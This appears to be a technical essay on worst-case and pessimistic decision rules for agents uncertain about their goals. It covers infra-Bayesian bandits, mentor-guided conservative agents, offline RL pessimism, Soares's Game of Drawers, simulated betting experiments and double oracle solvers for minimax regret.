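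A common objection is that an agent that always expects the worst would be paralysed by fears such as having a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replies that the prior can include a hypothesis that caps the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis fits and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about things it can't learn. Disasters it can't affect also don't influence its choice. If the agent assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that anything might happen, every action has the same worst case under that hypothesis, so its choice depends only on the other 95%.

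Shah questioned whether the agent must assume the worst about what remains uncertain, since assuming the best seemed to give similar results. Kosoy answered that only assuming the worst guarantees the agent a minimum reward. If the agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold, and one of them is true of the world, then in the long run it will get at least as much reward as that hypothesis lets it guarantee.

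### How fast such an agent learns

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and observes the results. In one example, a doctor adjusts a patient's drug doses each month. Some symptoms depend on the doses and on stable facts about the patient, which the doctor can learn. Another symptom comes and goes for reasons nobody understands. The doctor can treat each month as a round of a zero-sum game in which an opponent controls the unpredictable symptom but must respect the stable facts.

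Regret has a different meaning here. It is the agent's total shortfall, over all rounds, from the maximin value, which is the amount it could have guaranteed in each round if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy's bound on this regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

The agent keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence and selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It plays the best arm under that hypothesis until it has enough evidence to narrow the set. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, though it still assumes the worst about anything that hypothesis leaves open. If the hypothesis is wrong, playing the arm produces evidence against it, whereas a pessimistic agent might avoid the arm and never find out.

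The proof requires that one of the hypotheses is true, that a limited number of parameters describe them all, and that each one restricts average outcomes through linear equations. Weaker restrictions can be much harder to learn. Kosoy reports that when the reward is the only feedback and each hypothesis gives just an inequality, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.4", the regret bounds are often poor.

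*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a wider class of problems, including tasks with many steps. For these tasks, the regret bound grows with the number of episodes $T$ roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, while the earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. After a million episodes, ignoring the other factors in the bounds, the bound on the average shortfall is about a thousandth instead of a hundredth. The opponent may react to everything the agent has done so far. If the world is not hostile, the agent still earns at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. However, the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

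These bounds assume that the agent knows its reward function and can calculate its reward from its actions and observations. They therefore cover an uncertain goal only if the agent's observations show how well it is meeting that goal. This condition often fails for a user's true preferences, because the agent may get only an occasional correction.

### Choosing what to leave to the opponent

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a choice between two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also contains a trap that occasionally subtracts 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put ordinary probabilities on which arm was more likely to give the reward, but assumed the opponent chose whether the world was risky.

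When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, which is the expected regret from pulling the trapped arm once. A Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well. A Bayesian whose prior gave risky worlds only a 1% probability had a median regret of 610 and met a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the other two. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. Pulling the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent did this about 99 times and the Bayesian once.

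The Bayesian agent that failed had a prior that was wrong by a factor of 99. Each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, and each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave more reward would therefore avoid the trapped arm if it assigned the risky world a probability above 4%. A designer who is unsure whether the right probability is 1% or 99% could choose almost any prior in between and prevent most of the catastrophes. The experiment is stronger evidence against confident priors than for treating the uncertainty as an adversary.

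In another test, the opponent could choose new payoff probabilities in each round, from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second arm, and it wouldn't have switched no matter how often the first one paid more. That is sensible if an opponent sets the payoffs, but if they are stable, the agent is ignoring useful evidence. Kosoy's reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn therefore depends on the designer, who has to decide which questions to leave to the opponent.

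This choice is also central to a dispute about whether infra-Bayesian agents could learn human values. One commenter wondered whether such an agent would have any reason to study what people want, since if the opponent always picks the worst values that are still possible, learning more might rule out the best cases without improving the worst. But learning does improve the worst case in the signal example, where the agent's guarantee rises from 3 to 3.75 because the opponent has to choose the goal before the signal arrives and can't change how reliable the signal is. If the opponent also controlled the signal, learning would be pointless.

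Another participant objected that an agent that reasons about worst cases may need a strange-looking utility function to behave well, so people who checked its stated values might be unable to tell whether it had learned the right ones. The first commenter replied that the agent's utility function can't vary much, because the agent has to match people's preferences among gambles as well as among certain outcomes. That is true if the agent maximizes expected utility, but an agent that also guards against an opponent can choose differently with the same utilities, as C and A did in the table. The objection therefore has some merit, although a designer who knows the decision rule could allow for it.

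### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust. The agent has a prior over models of the world, each of which predicts both observations and rewards, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches at least $\beta$. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected models. With $\beta=0.95$, the models it ignores have a combined probability of at most 5%.

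To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, then calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also does this whenever its pessimistic value is zero, which means that every policy open to it might earn nothing.

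Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to favour the first, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, $\mu$ the true model of the world and $w(\mu)$ its prior probability. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most

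$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

To see why, take a second model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, both models make the same predictions, so the ratio of the second model's probability to the first's stays fixed at $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model stays on the agent's list, and any policy that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or, if everything else might also earn nothing, defers to the mentor.

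Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even recognize it as dangerous, but the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If the true model starts with a probability of 0.01 and the second model is a thousandth as likely, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. An agent that takes such unlikely models seriously will find, early on, that almost any action might lead to zero reward, so it will leave most decisions to the mentor. Watching the mentor for a long time first can help by making the true model more probable.

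The theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are both among the agent's models, an assumption infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid. They also require that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive number, and that its models are rich enough to detect $E$. The ideal agent generally requires far more computation than is feasible. The performance result measures success by observed rewards, so it guarantees little if those rewards are a bad proxy. The safety result still holds with a bad proxy, because it limits what the agent does for the first time regardless of what the rewards represent. But it doesn't protect against harm that the mentor has already caused.

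### Learning from a fixed record

Some agents have no mentor and can't experiment, so they have to choose a policy from records of past decisions, such as hospital files. Optimism then loses its usual benefit, because the agent can't try an uncertain option and learn from the result before settling on a policy.

Suppose an agent has a record of 100 trials of an option worth 0.6 on average, and one trial each of twenty other options worth nothing on average. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1, at least one of the twenty will look better than the good option more than 99% of the time, so an agent that picks the option with the highest raw average will nearly always choose badly. This is the optimizer's curse with estimates of unequal quality. If the agent first subtracts 3 divided by the square root of the number of trials from each average, the good option loses 0.3,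 the others lose 3 each, and the agent picks the good option about 99% of the time.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a general version for decisions with many steps. Their agent subtracts a margin of error $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from its estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. If the margins are wide enough to cover the errors, its shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

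$$2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The expectation in the bound is taken over the path that the best policy would take, so the agent needs good data only about what that policy does. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues show that no method has a much better worst case.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives less support to pessimism. It studies a single choice among options that have each been tried a fixed number of times. An agent can subtract a margin from each option's average result, add a margin, or leave the averages unchanged. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with a suitable margin, all three methods have the best possible worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that any method that does as well as possible in one problem will do arbitrarily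 worse than the best method in some other problem.

Pessimism can lose if the example is reversed, so that the option worth 0.6 has one trial and each of the twenty worthless options has 100. The pessimist then misses the good option about 99% of the time, while an optimist, which adds the margin, almost always finds it. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 options. The pessimist did best when the record contained many trials of a good option, and the optimist did best when it contained few trials of the good options and many of the bad ones.

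The two sets of results are compatible because they judge methods differently. Jin and colleagues' bound gets smaller as the record covers the best policy better. Xiao and colleagues' first comparison takes the worst case over all problems with the same number of trials, including those where the best option has the fewest. But they also give some reasons to favour pessimism. With ten options, a random five of which have plenty of data, their upper bound on regret is lower for the pessimist than for the optimist at least 99.6% of the time. Pessimism also does well by a criterion that allows for how hard it is to estimate the best option's value in each problem. In practice, records produced by competent people usually suit a pessimist, because such people tend to repeat what works.

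A Bayesian agent needs no separate penalty for uncertainty. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives a short proof that maximizing average reward also minimizes average regret, even when the agent has only a fixed record. The average given the data already discounts unreliable estimates, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy. If the prior for each option has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, an estimate of 0.6 from 100 trials shrinks to 0.54, while an estimate of 2 from a single lucky trial shrinks to 0.17. The agent therefore chooses the well-tested option without subtracting any margin. The proof assumes that the prior describes the problems the agent will face. If it doesn't, a pessimist's margin can still help.

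None of these methods corrects for recorded rewards that measure the wrong thing. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the same process the agent will face, and Xiao and colleagues treat the recorded results as fair samples of what each option is worth. If 10,000 reviews all overrate a kettle by one star, a pessimistic agent's margin shrinks almost to nothing while the error stays at one star. To protect against a mistaken goal, the margin has to reflect how far the recorded reward might differ from what the user wants, and more records of the same kind can't reveal that.

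## Cases where pessimism chooses badly

A pessimistic agent gives up some average reward for protection against the worst case. In a few simple problems, it gets very little protection for what it gives up, and in one it takes a gamble most people would call reckless.

### The Game of Drawers

In *Knightian uncertainty*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes a game with two boxes. The player faces one of the boxes without knowing which, and must open either drawer A or drawer B.

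| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average gain $3) | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average gain $5) |
| Drawer B | $2 for certain | $10 for certain |

Soares expects most people to open drawer B. A player who applies maximin to the question of which box it is, but treats the bets inside as fair, opens drawer A instead, because drawer A averages at least $3 whichever box it is and drawer B at least $2. That player loses $1,000 with 99% probability.

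This happens because the imagined opponent chooses the box but doesn't control the bet. A maximin agent that is uncertain about its goal also averages over everything except the goal. If the boxes were goals and the dollars were points of reward, it would open drawer A too.

If the opponent also controlled the result of the bet, the player would open drawer B, because drawer A might lose $1,000. But Soares points out that nobody can treat all uncertainty as if an opponent controlled it. There is always some chance that the world is much stranger than it looks, so every option has a terrible worst case. The player has to treat only some uncertainty as adversarial, and Soares thinks the choice of where to draw the line is arbitrary.

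He himself thinks caution belongs in the utilities. He imagines choosing between a certain $100 and a bet on a thousand-sided die, which costs him $898 if the die shows 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The bet is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but he would take the $100, because losing $898 would hurt more than the extra dollar would help. If the same numbers were utilities, he would take the bet, since they would already include the pain of losing.

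This distinction resolves most of the puzzle about the drawers. If the payoffs are in dollars, then for someone with $10,000 who values wealth by its logarithm, drawer A in Box 1 is about as bad as losing $772 for certain, so she opens drawer B even under maximin. If the payoffs are utilities, drawer A is the better drawer in Box 1, and the 99% chance of a loss is no reason to avoid it. But the player still gives up 5 in Box 2 to gain 1 in Box 1, which is a bad trade unless Box 1 is at least five times as likely as Box 2.

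Soares's advice is harder to follow when the goal itself is in doubt. A designer can build caution about outcomes into each candidate goal, but she must still decide how to weigh a bad result under one goal against a good result under another. She can do this by placing value on doing about equally well under each goal, as in the Bayesian reading of Hansen and Sargent's penalty. That is the kind of solution Soares wants, but the designer still has to choose how much value to place on it.

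His other main example concerns a tennis match that has already finished. A trusted friend gives you a complicated logical statement that is true exactly if Anabel won, and you haven't worked out whether it is true. You might say that your probability should be either 0 or 1, but you don't know which. If your uncertainty set contains those two values, any bet is certain to lose under one of them, so under maximin you refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one.

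This case depends on you having to name a player. If you instead toss a coin to decide whom to back, you have an even chance of winning no matter who won the match, so your worst-case average payoff is about half a billion times your stake.

Soares accepts pessimism as a rule of thumb, because people are overconfident and an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many. He would also play defensively against a real adversary. A reader of his essay gives the example of someone who flips a coin, looks at it and then offers you a bet. You may think heads and tails equally likely, but you shouldn't agree in advance to take either side. A Bayesian can handle this without maximin by treating the offer as evidence about how the coin landed.

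### Opposed goals

Suppose a maximin program controls the temperature of an office, and its uncertainty set contains a reward function that favours warmth and its negative, which favours cold. Today's temperature scores zero under both. Each degree of warming gains 1 under one function and loses 1 under the other, so the program leaves the temperature alone, even if the evidence makes it 90% likely that people want more warmth. A Bayesian program with the same evidence would expect to gain 0.8 per degree of warming.

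Pessimism can keep an agent at the status quo even when its candidate goals aren't exact opposites. If three candidate goals each count one department's share of a fixed budget, the gains and losses from any change add up to zero, so raising one share must lower at least one other. Where the minimax theorem holds, the agent can't improve on the status quo in the worst case exactly when there is a prior in the set under which no alternative is better on average. A designer who keeps adding goals to be safe may create such a prior without noticing.

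Doing nothing is sensible if nobody knows whether people want the office warmer or colder, especially if a mistake would be hard to reverse. But someone who has evidence about what people want should use it to limit the probabilities the opponent can choose. If the opponent must give the warmth goal a probability of at least 0.6, each degree of warming gains at least 0.2 on average, so the program can act.

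### A large sacrifice for a tiny chance

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong objects that an agent maximizing the minimum of several goals may give up any amount of one valuable thing for a tiny chance of improving another.

Suppose a town's prosperity stands at 1,000. Under Goal 1, only prosperity matters. Under Goal 2, prosperity counts only if the river is clean, and at present the river is filthy, so the score is zero. A plan would reduce prosperity to 1 and give a one-in-a-million chance of cleaning the river:

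| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry out the plan | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The maximin agent carries out the plan. It would do so even if prosperity scored a trillion under Goal 1, because that score doesn't affect its choice as long as the score under Goal 2 is lower. A Bayesian would carry out the plan only if Goal 2 were about a billion times as likely as Goal 1.

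Armstrong admits the comparison is a little unfair, because he designed his average with some care and then took a crude minimum. A defender of maximin can refine the minimum by setting the status quo to zero under each goal. The plan then scores −999 under Goal 1 and 0.000001 under Goal 2, so the agent rejects it.

However, the same agent also rejects a plan that would lose 0.01 under Goal 1 and gain 1,000 under Goal 2.

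### Estimating how often a user prefers something

A standard example from statistics shows a milder failure in a more ordinary task. Suppose a program wants to know how often a user prefers a quiet kettle to a fast one. It shows her $n$ random pairs, and she picks the quiet kettle $X$ times. The program's loss is the square of the error in its estimate. The obvious estimate is the plain frequency, $X/n$, but the one with the smallest worst-case average loss is

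$$\frac{X+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n}$$

The program behaves as if it had seen $\sqrt n$ extra choices, half of them for each kind of kettle. If the true proportion is $\theta$, its average squared error is

$$\frac{n\,\theta(1-\theta)+n\left(\tfrac12-\theta\right)^2}{(n+\sqrt n)^2}=\frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt n)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from chance and the second from the pull toward one half. They always sum to $n/4$, so the opponent can't increase the error by choosing one proportion over another. The plain frequency has an average squared error of $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, which is largest when the user is indifferent and close to zero when she nearly always makes the same choice.

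With 100 choices, the worst-case estimate has a lower expected squared error than the plain frequency only if the true proportion lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Its advantage is greatest at one half, where its squared error is 17% lower. If the user prefers the quiet kettle 95% of the time, the worst-case estimate's squared error is more than four times that of the plain frequency, and its typical error is 4.5 percentage points instead of 2.2. With 10,000 choices, its squared error is lower only between about 0.43 and 0.57, by at most 2%, and at 95% it is five times as large.

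The estimate is also the Bayesian one for a prior centred on one half, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for 100 choices and 0.05 for 10,000. A program that really held these beliefs would be more confident that the user was nearly indifferent simply because it planned to ask her more questions.

In this case pessimism does little damage, since an error of a few percentage points will rarely matter. The result also depends on how the program scores errors. If it divides each squared error by $\theta(1-\theta)$, so that errors count for more when the user has a strong preference, the plain frequency has the same average loss everywhere and becomes the estimate with the lowest worst-case loss. With plain squared error, the program can avoid most of the extra error from pessimism by adding only one imaginary choice for each kind of kettle, as a Bayesian would if all proportions seemed equally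 likely at the start. After 100 choices, the squared error of that estimate is 4% lower than the plain frequency's when the true proportion is 50%, and 13% higher when it is 95%.

### Simulated bettors

Constructed cases show that pessimism can fail, but not how often. A bad prior can easily make the Bayesian rule fail in a constructed case too. Philosophers Mantas Radzvilas and William Peden, with Francesco De Pretis and others, have instead compared decision rules over millions of simulated bets, which shows how often each rule does badly, at least for one kind of problem.

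In their game, a player watches four tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and may then bet on the fifth. The computer draws a random price between 0 and 1. At a price of 0.55, a bet on heads wins 0.45 or loses 0.55, and a bet on tails wins 0.55 or loses 0.45. Abstaining pays nothing. The player remembers every toss, including those it didn't bet on. Each test has 1,000 games, and the researchers ran 1,000 tests for each of five coins, which land heads 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, so each player faced five million games.

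One player, called Stan, is a Bayesian who starts out thinking all biases are equally likely. Most of the others use a set of priors. At one extreme, the player reasons as if it had already seen 99 heads and one tail, and at the other, as if it had seen one head and 99 tails.

In *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) show how slowly such a set narrows. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the set still contains every probability of heads from 0.2 to 0.984. If a bet on heads costs 0.55, it could lose as much as 0.35 on average, and a bet on tails could lose as much as 0.434, so the maximin player abstains. Stan puts the probability of heads at 0.93 and bets on heads, expecting to win 0.38.

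Over 1,000 games, the maximin player abstained about 77 times and the minimax regret player about 25 times, regardless of the coin. The maximin player abstained more often because it does so whenever the price falls inside its range of probabilities, while the regret player does so only when the price falls in the middle third of that range. The maximin player had the lowest profits. Among the players with a set of priors, the most profitable was an optimist that gave the best case three times as much weight as the worst.

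The pessimistic players' lower profits did not come with better protection against losses. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis report in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* that Stan ended up with a net loss less often than any of the players with a set of priors. A player that abstains early has no winnings to cover its later losses. The regret player had a net loss almost as rarely as Stan, while the maximin player had one more often than most players.

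Pessimistic players do better when the uncertainty set is smaller. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023), in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, replaced the set of priors with a confidence interval, a range of biases calculated from the tosses alone. With 99% intervals, the maximin player abstained 44 to 71 times per 1,000 games, depending on the coin. With 50% intervals, which are much narrower, it abstained 13 to 20 times. Three of the players that used 50% intervals matched Stan. The maximin player did not, but it avoided losing money overall, even with a fair coin.

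The researchers also scored players out of 100 on how closely their choices matched those of someone who knew the coin's bias. After 250 games in the 2023 study, Stan scored 99.8, while the maximin player scored 90.3 with 99% intervals and 92.4 with 95% intervals. In slides with the same title as that study, De Pretis, Peden and Radzvilas (2024) give the maximin player only 84.4 with the wide set of priors and the regret player 93.9. These scores somewhat exaggerate the harm from pessimism, because the formula deducts points for abstaining.

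*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) reports that no player tested so far has beaten Stan overall. It also gives an example in which the set of priors leads to a loss without any pessimism. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has come up heads in eight of nine tosses, and a bet on heads is priced at 0.7. Stan correctly bets on heads. The optimist still gives tails a probability as high as 0.92, so it bets on tails and loses 0.2 on average. A maximin player would have abstained and lost nothing. With the widest possible set of priors, even 100 heads in a row would leave every probability from 0 to 1 open, so no decision rule could use the evidence.

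Stan's success depends on a prior that suits the test, since the five coins are spread evenly across the range. With the coin that lands heads 10% of the time, a Bayesian that starts as if it had seen 99 heads and one tail loses 0.32 in the first game, averaged over prices. The maximin player gains 0.04 and Stan gains 0.38. Pessimism therefore does much worse than a good prior, but much better than a stubborn bad one.

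The game also favors players that learn quickly, because the coin never changes, the price is random, and every toss provides evidence whether or not the player bets. Radzvilas and colleagues warn that their results don't extend to decisions that people must make without learning anything first. An agent that gets no feedback about its true goal is in that situation, so we can learn little from these simulations about what it should do.

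### Which failures have a cure

Minimax regret prevents some of these failures, and other changes to the problem prevent others. This table assumes that the agent can randomize, except in the betting game, where the players had to choose a single action:

| Case | Choice under minimax regret | What would change the maximin choice |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Drawers | Drawer B five times in six | Letting the opponent control the bets |
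| Opposed goals | The middle of the possible range | Limiting the opponent's choice of probabilities |
| Prosperity and the river | Almost always reject the plan | Scoring each goal from the status quo |
| Estimating a preference | Same as maximin | Scoring errors differently |
| Betting on coins | Abstain a third as often | A narrower set |

Pessimism chooses badly in the Game of Drawers, the office temperature example and the coin bets mainly because the uncertainty set is wrong. In the Game of Drawers, the set covers the box but leaves out the bets. In the office, it leaves out the evidence that people want more warmth, and in the coin bets, it gives too much weight to tosses that never happened. A designer can correct these mistakes and still use a worst-case rule.

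Minimax regret works best in the river case. The largest possible regret is a millionth of a point for leaving things as they are and 999 points for the plan, so the agent leaves things as they are. The rule is less dependable elsewhere. If drawer B in Box 2 held $5.50 instead of $10, the largest regret would be $0.50 for drawer A and $1 for drawer B, so a player who had to commit to one drawer would take the gamble again. In the tennis example, someone who must name a player or refuse to bet will still refuse under minimax regret, because backing the loser has a slightly larger regret than not betting.

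With opposed goals, minimax regret can lead to a change that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose the program could warm the office by up to nine degrees or cool it by up to one. Minimax regret would have it warm the office by four degrees, the middle of the range, only because there is more room to go up than down. Maximin's choice to leave the temperature alone seems better.

The kettle estimate is the clearest failure of worst-case choice itself. The uncertainty set is reasonable, since a program that knows nothing about the user should allow every proportion from 0 to 1. Minimizing worst-case regret instead would give the same estimate, because a perfect estimate has zero loss whatever the true proportion. The program makes much larger errors for users with strong preferences in exchange for slightly smaller ones for users who are nearly indifferent, and it can't weigh one against the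 other without some idea of how common each kind of user is. If all proportions are equally likely, the worst-case estimate's average squared error is 24% higher than the plain frequency's with 100 choices and 47% higher with 10,000.

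## Solving for the worst-case reward as a game

The four-option table is small enough to solve by hand. But an agent that acts over many steps may have more policies than anyone could list, and its uncertainty set may contain infinitely many reward functions. Computer scientists can still often find the policy with the best worst-case reward by examining only a small part of the game.

### Two programs

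Write $f(s,a)$ for a policy's visit frequencies (how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less) and $r\cdot f$ for its expected reward. The visits to each state have to match the visits that lead into it:

$$\sum_a f(s,a)=\alpha(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,f(s',a')$$

Here $\alpha(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. These equations are linear in $f$, and so is the expected reward. Among the frequencies that satisfy them, the maximin agent solves

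$$\max_{f,\,z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad r\cdot f\ge z\ \text{ for every } r\in\mathcal R$$

For minimax regret, let $g$ be the visit frequencies of any rival policy:

$$\min_{f,\,\delta}\ \delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad r\cdot g-r\cdot f\le\delta\ \text{ for every } r\in\mathcal R\text{ and every } g$$

If the uncertainty set is a short list of reward functions, maximizing worst-case reward and minimizing worst-case regret are both linear programs, which standard software solves quickly. The regret program needs only one constraint per reward function, because regret is measured against the best policy for that function.

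The worst-case reward becomes hard to find when a user gives a lower and an upper bound for each of many rewards. With 50 unknown rewards, the set of possible reward functions has $2^{50}$ corners, more than a quadrillion, and the largest regret could occur at any of them.

Maximin avoids this problem because visit frequencies are never negative. For any policy, the opponent does the most damage by setting every reward to its lower bound, so the agent only has to plan for those lower bounds. It ignores the upper bounds, so it values an action worth between 0 and 100 the same as one worth exactly 0.

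For a given rival policy, a regret opponent sets the reward to the bottom of its range wherever the agent goes more often than the rival, and to the top wherever the rival goes more often. But the best rival and the worst rewards depend on each other, so the opponent has to search for both together.

### The double oracle method

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) describes a way to solve such games without writing them out in full. For example, a robot has to cross a building while an opponent watches through sensors. The robot is given the map and the possible sensor locations, but can't detect the sensors. It needs a route, or a random choice among routes, that keeps its expected cost low wherever the opponent puts the sensors.

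The method starts by allowing each side a single choice, then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game that contains only the choices allowed so far. This gives each side a mixture, meaning a set of probabilities over its choices.
2. Find the robot's best reply to the opponent's mixture among all possible routes.
3. Find the opponent's best reply to the robot's mixture among all possible sensor placements.
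4. Add both replies to the small game, or stop if neither is new.

The "oracles" are the two procedures that find best replies. When neither finds anything new, each mixture is a best reply to the other in the full game, so the robot has its worst-case solution. The method eventually stops if both sides have finitely many choices.

The agent's best reply is usually easier to find than the opponent's. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2016), in *A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data*, show that the best reply to a mixture of scenarios is whatever would be best in the average scenario. When rewards are uncertain, the agent can therefore find its best reply in each round with an ordinary Bayesian planner, using the opponent's mixture as the prior.

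### A run on the four-option table

To find the minimax regret choice, start with option A against Goal 1:

| Round | Agent's options | Opponent's goals | Regret in the small game | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | Goal 2 |
| 2 | A | 1, 2 | 5 | B |
| 3 | A, B | 1, 2 | 2.5 | C |
| 4 | A, B, C | 1, 2 | 2 | None |

In the first round, A is perfect for Goal 1, but the opponent finds that A has a regret of 5 under Goal 2. The agent then adds B, which is best for Goal 2. In the third round, the agent chooses between A and B with equal probability, and the opponent does the same with the two goals. The agent's best reply to the opponent's mix is C, with a regret of 2, so the final answer must lie between 2 and 2.5. Once the agent has C, neither side can improve.

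The method never uses N or Goal 3. It only needs to find the best reply whenever a better one exists, so it doesn't have to list every option or goal.

If the scores are rewards instead of regrets, the same method adds Goal 3 and then N, and stops with a guaranteed reward of 0.1. Each run solves its game correctly, but the second result is not evidence that the agent should do nothing.

### Large games and poor replies

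Double oracle can be much faster than solving the full linear program. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues needed 8,713 seconds for the full program and 18 seconds with double oracle, which took 30 rounds. The biggest savings came partly from the full program running low on memory. In an example with 32 placements, the opponent put 99% of its probability on four of them. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that the method works best when the solution uses few of the available choices, as it does here.

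*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) reports that the method usually solves large games in tens or hundreds of rounds, but it also constructs games that take exponentially many. In one, two players each name a number, and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The best reply to a set of low numbers is never more than one above the highest of them, so the method's highest number rises by at most one each round, although the solution is to name the highest number allowed. With 20-digit binary numbers, the method needs on the order of a million rounds.

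Other ways of choosing the mixtures can help. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that rules that use only the small game's payoffs can make arbitrarily slow progress in games where a different rule would finish in a few rounds. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) studies games in which a few unknown strategies always beat the rest, as sensible arguments beat random strings of words in a debate. The computation its learning method needs per round doesn't depend on the total number of strategies.

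A harder problem is that programs often can't find exact best replies. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) explains that if every reply comes within $\epsilon$ of the best one, the solution does too, but that replies learned by neural networks have no such bound. Checking the answer afterwards is hard for the same reason. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that outside small games, researchers have to use learned replies to estimate how far the answer is from the solution.

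A weak search for bad goals makes a policy look safer than it is. If the opponent had failed to find Goal 2 in the first round, the method would have stopped with A and reported a regret of 0, when the true figure was 5. A weak search by the agent doesn't cause this error. If the agent had failed to find C in the third round, it would have stopped with a coin toss between A and B and correctly reported a largest regret of 2.5, though that is higher than necessary.

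### Choosing what to ask a user

Regan and Boutilier used the regret game to decide which questions to ask a user. Their program asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint of its current bounds, so each answer halves the gap between them.

They compared two ways to choose the next question. The first is to ask about the reward with the largest gap. The second, which they call the current-solution method, is to multiply each gap by how often the agent's current policy or the opponent's rival policy takes the corresponding action, whichever is larger, and ask about the reward with the highest product. They paired each method with maximin policies and with minimax regret policies, then tested all four combinations on 20 randomly generated problems. Each problem had ten states and five actions, so there were 50 unknown rewards.

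Minimax regret policies had much lower true regret than maximin policies, meaning they came closer to the best policy for the simulated user's actual reward function. With current-solution questions, the minimax regret agent had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. After fewer than 100 questions on average, its largest possible regret was zero, so its policy was provably optimal. It also had a higher guaranteed reward than both maximin agents, except at the very start, because its questions were more informative.

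The agent did this without learning most of the rewards. Asking about the largest gap each time reduced the total width of the gaps to 15.6% of its original value, while the current-solution questions reduced it only to 67.8%. The agent asked no current-solution questions about most actions and as many as eight about a few important ones.

In a second test, agents divided three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 90 states and ten actions, and so 900 rewards. The regret agent's largest possible regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. The regret agent asked about only 12% of the rewards, while the maximin agent that used current-solution questions asked about 68%.

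These results are good evidence against maximin for this kind of problem. The maximin agent plans as if every reward were at its lower bound, while the true rewards in the random problems were spread across a range. The results are weaker evidence about the Bayesian rule, because Regan and Boutilier didn't test an agent that planned with an average reward function.

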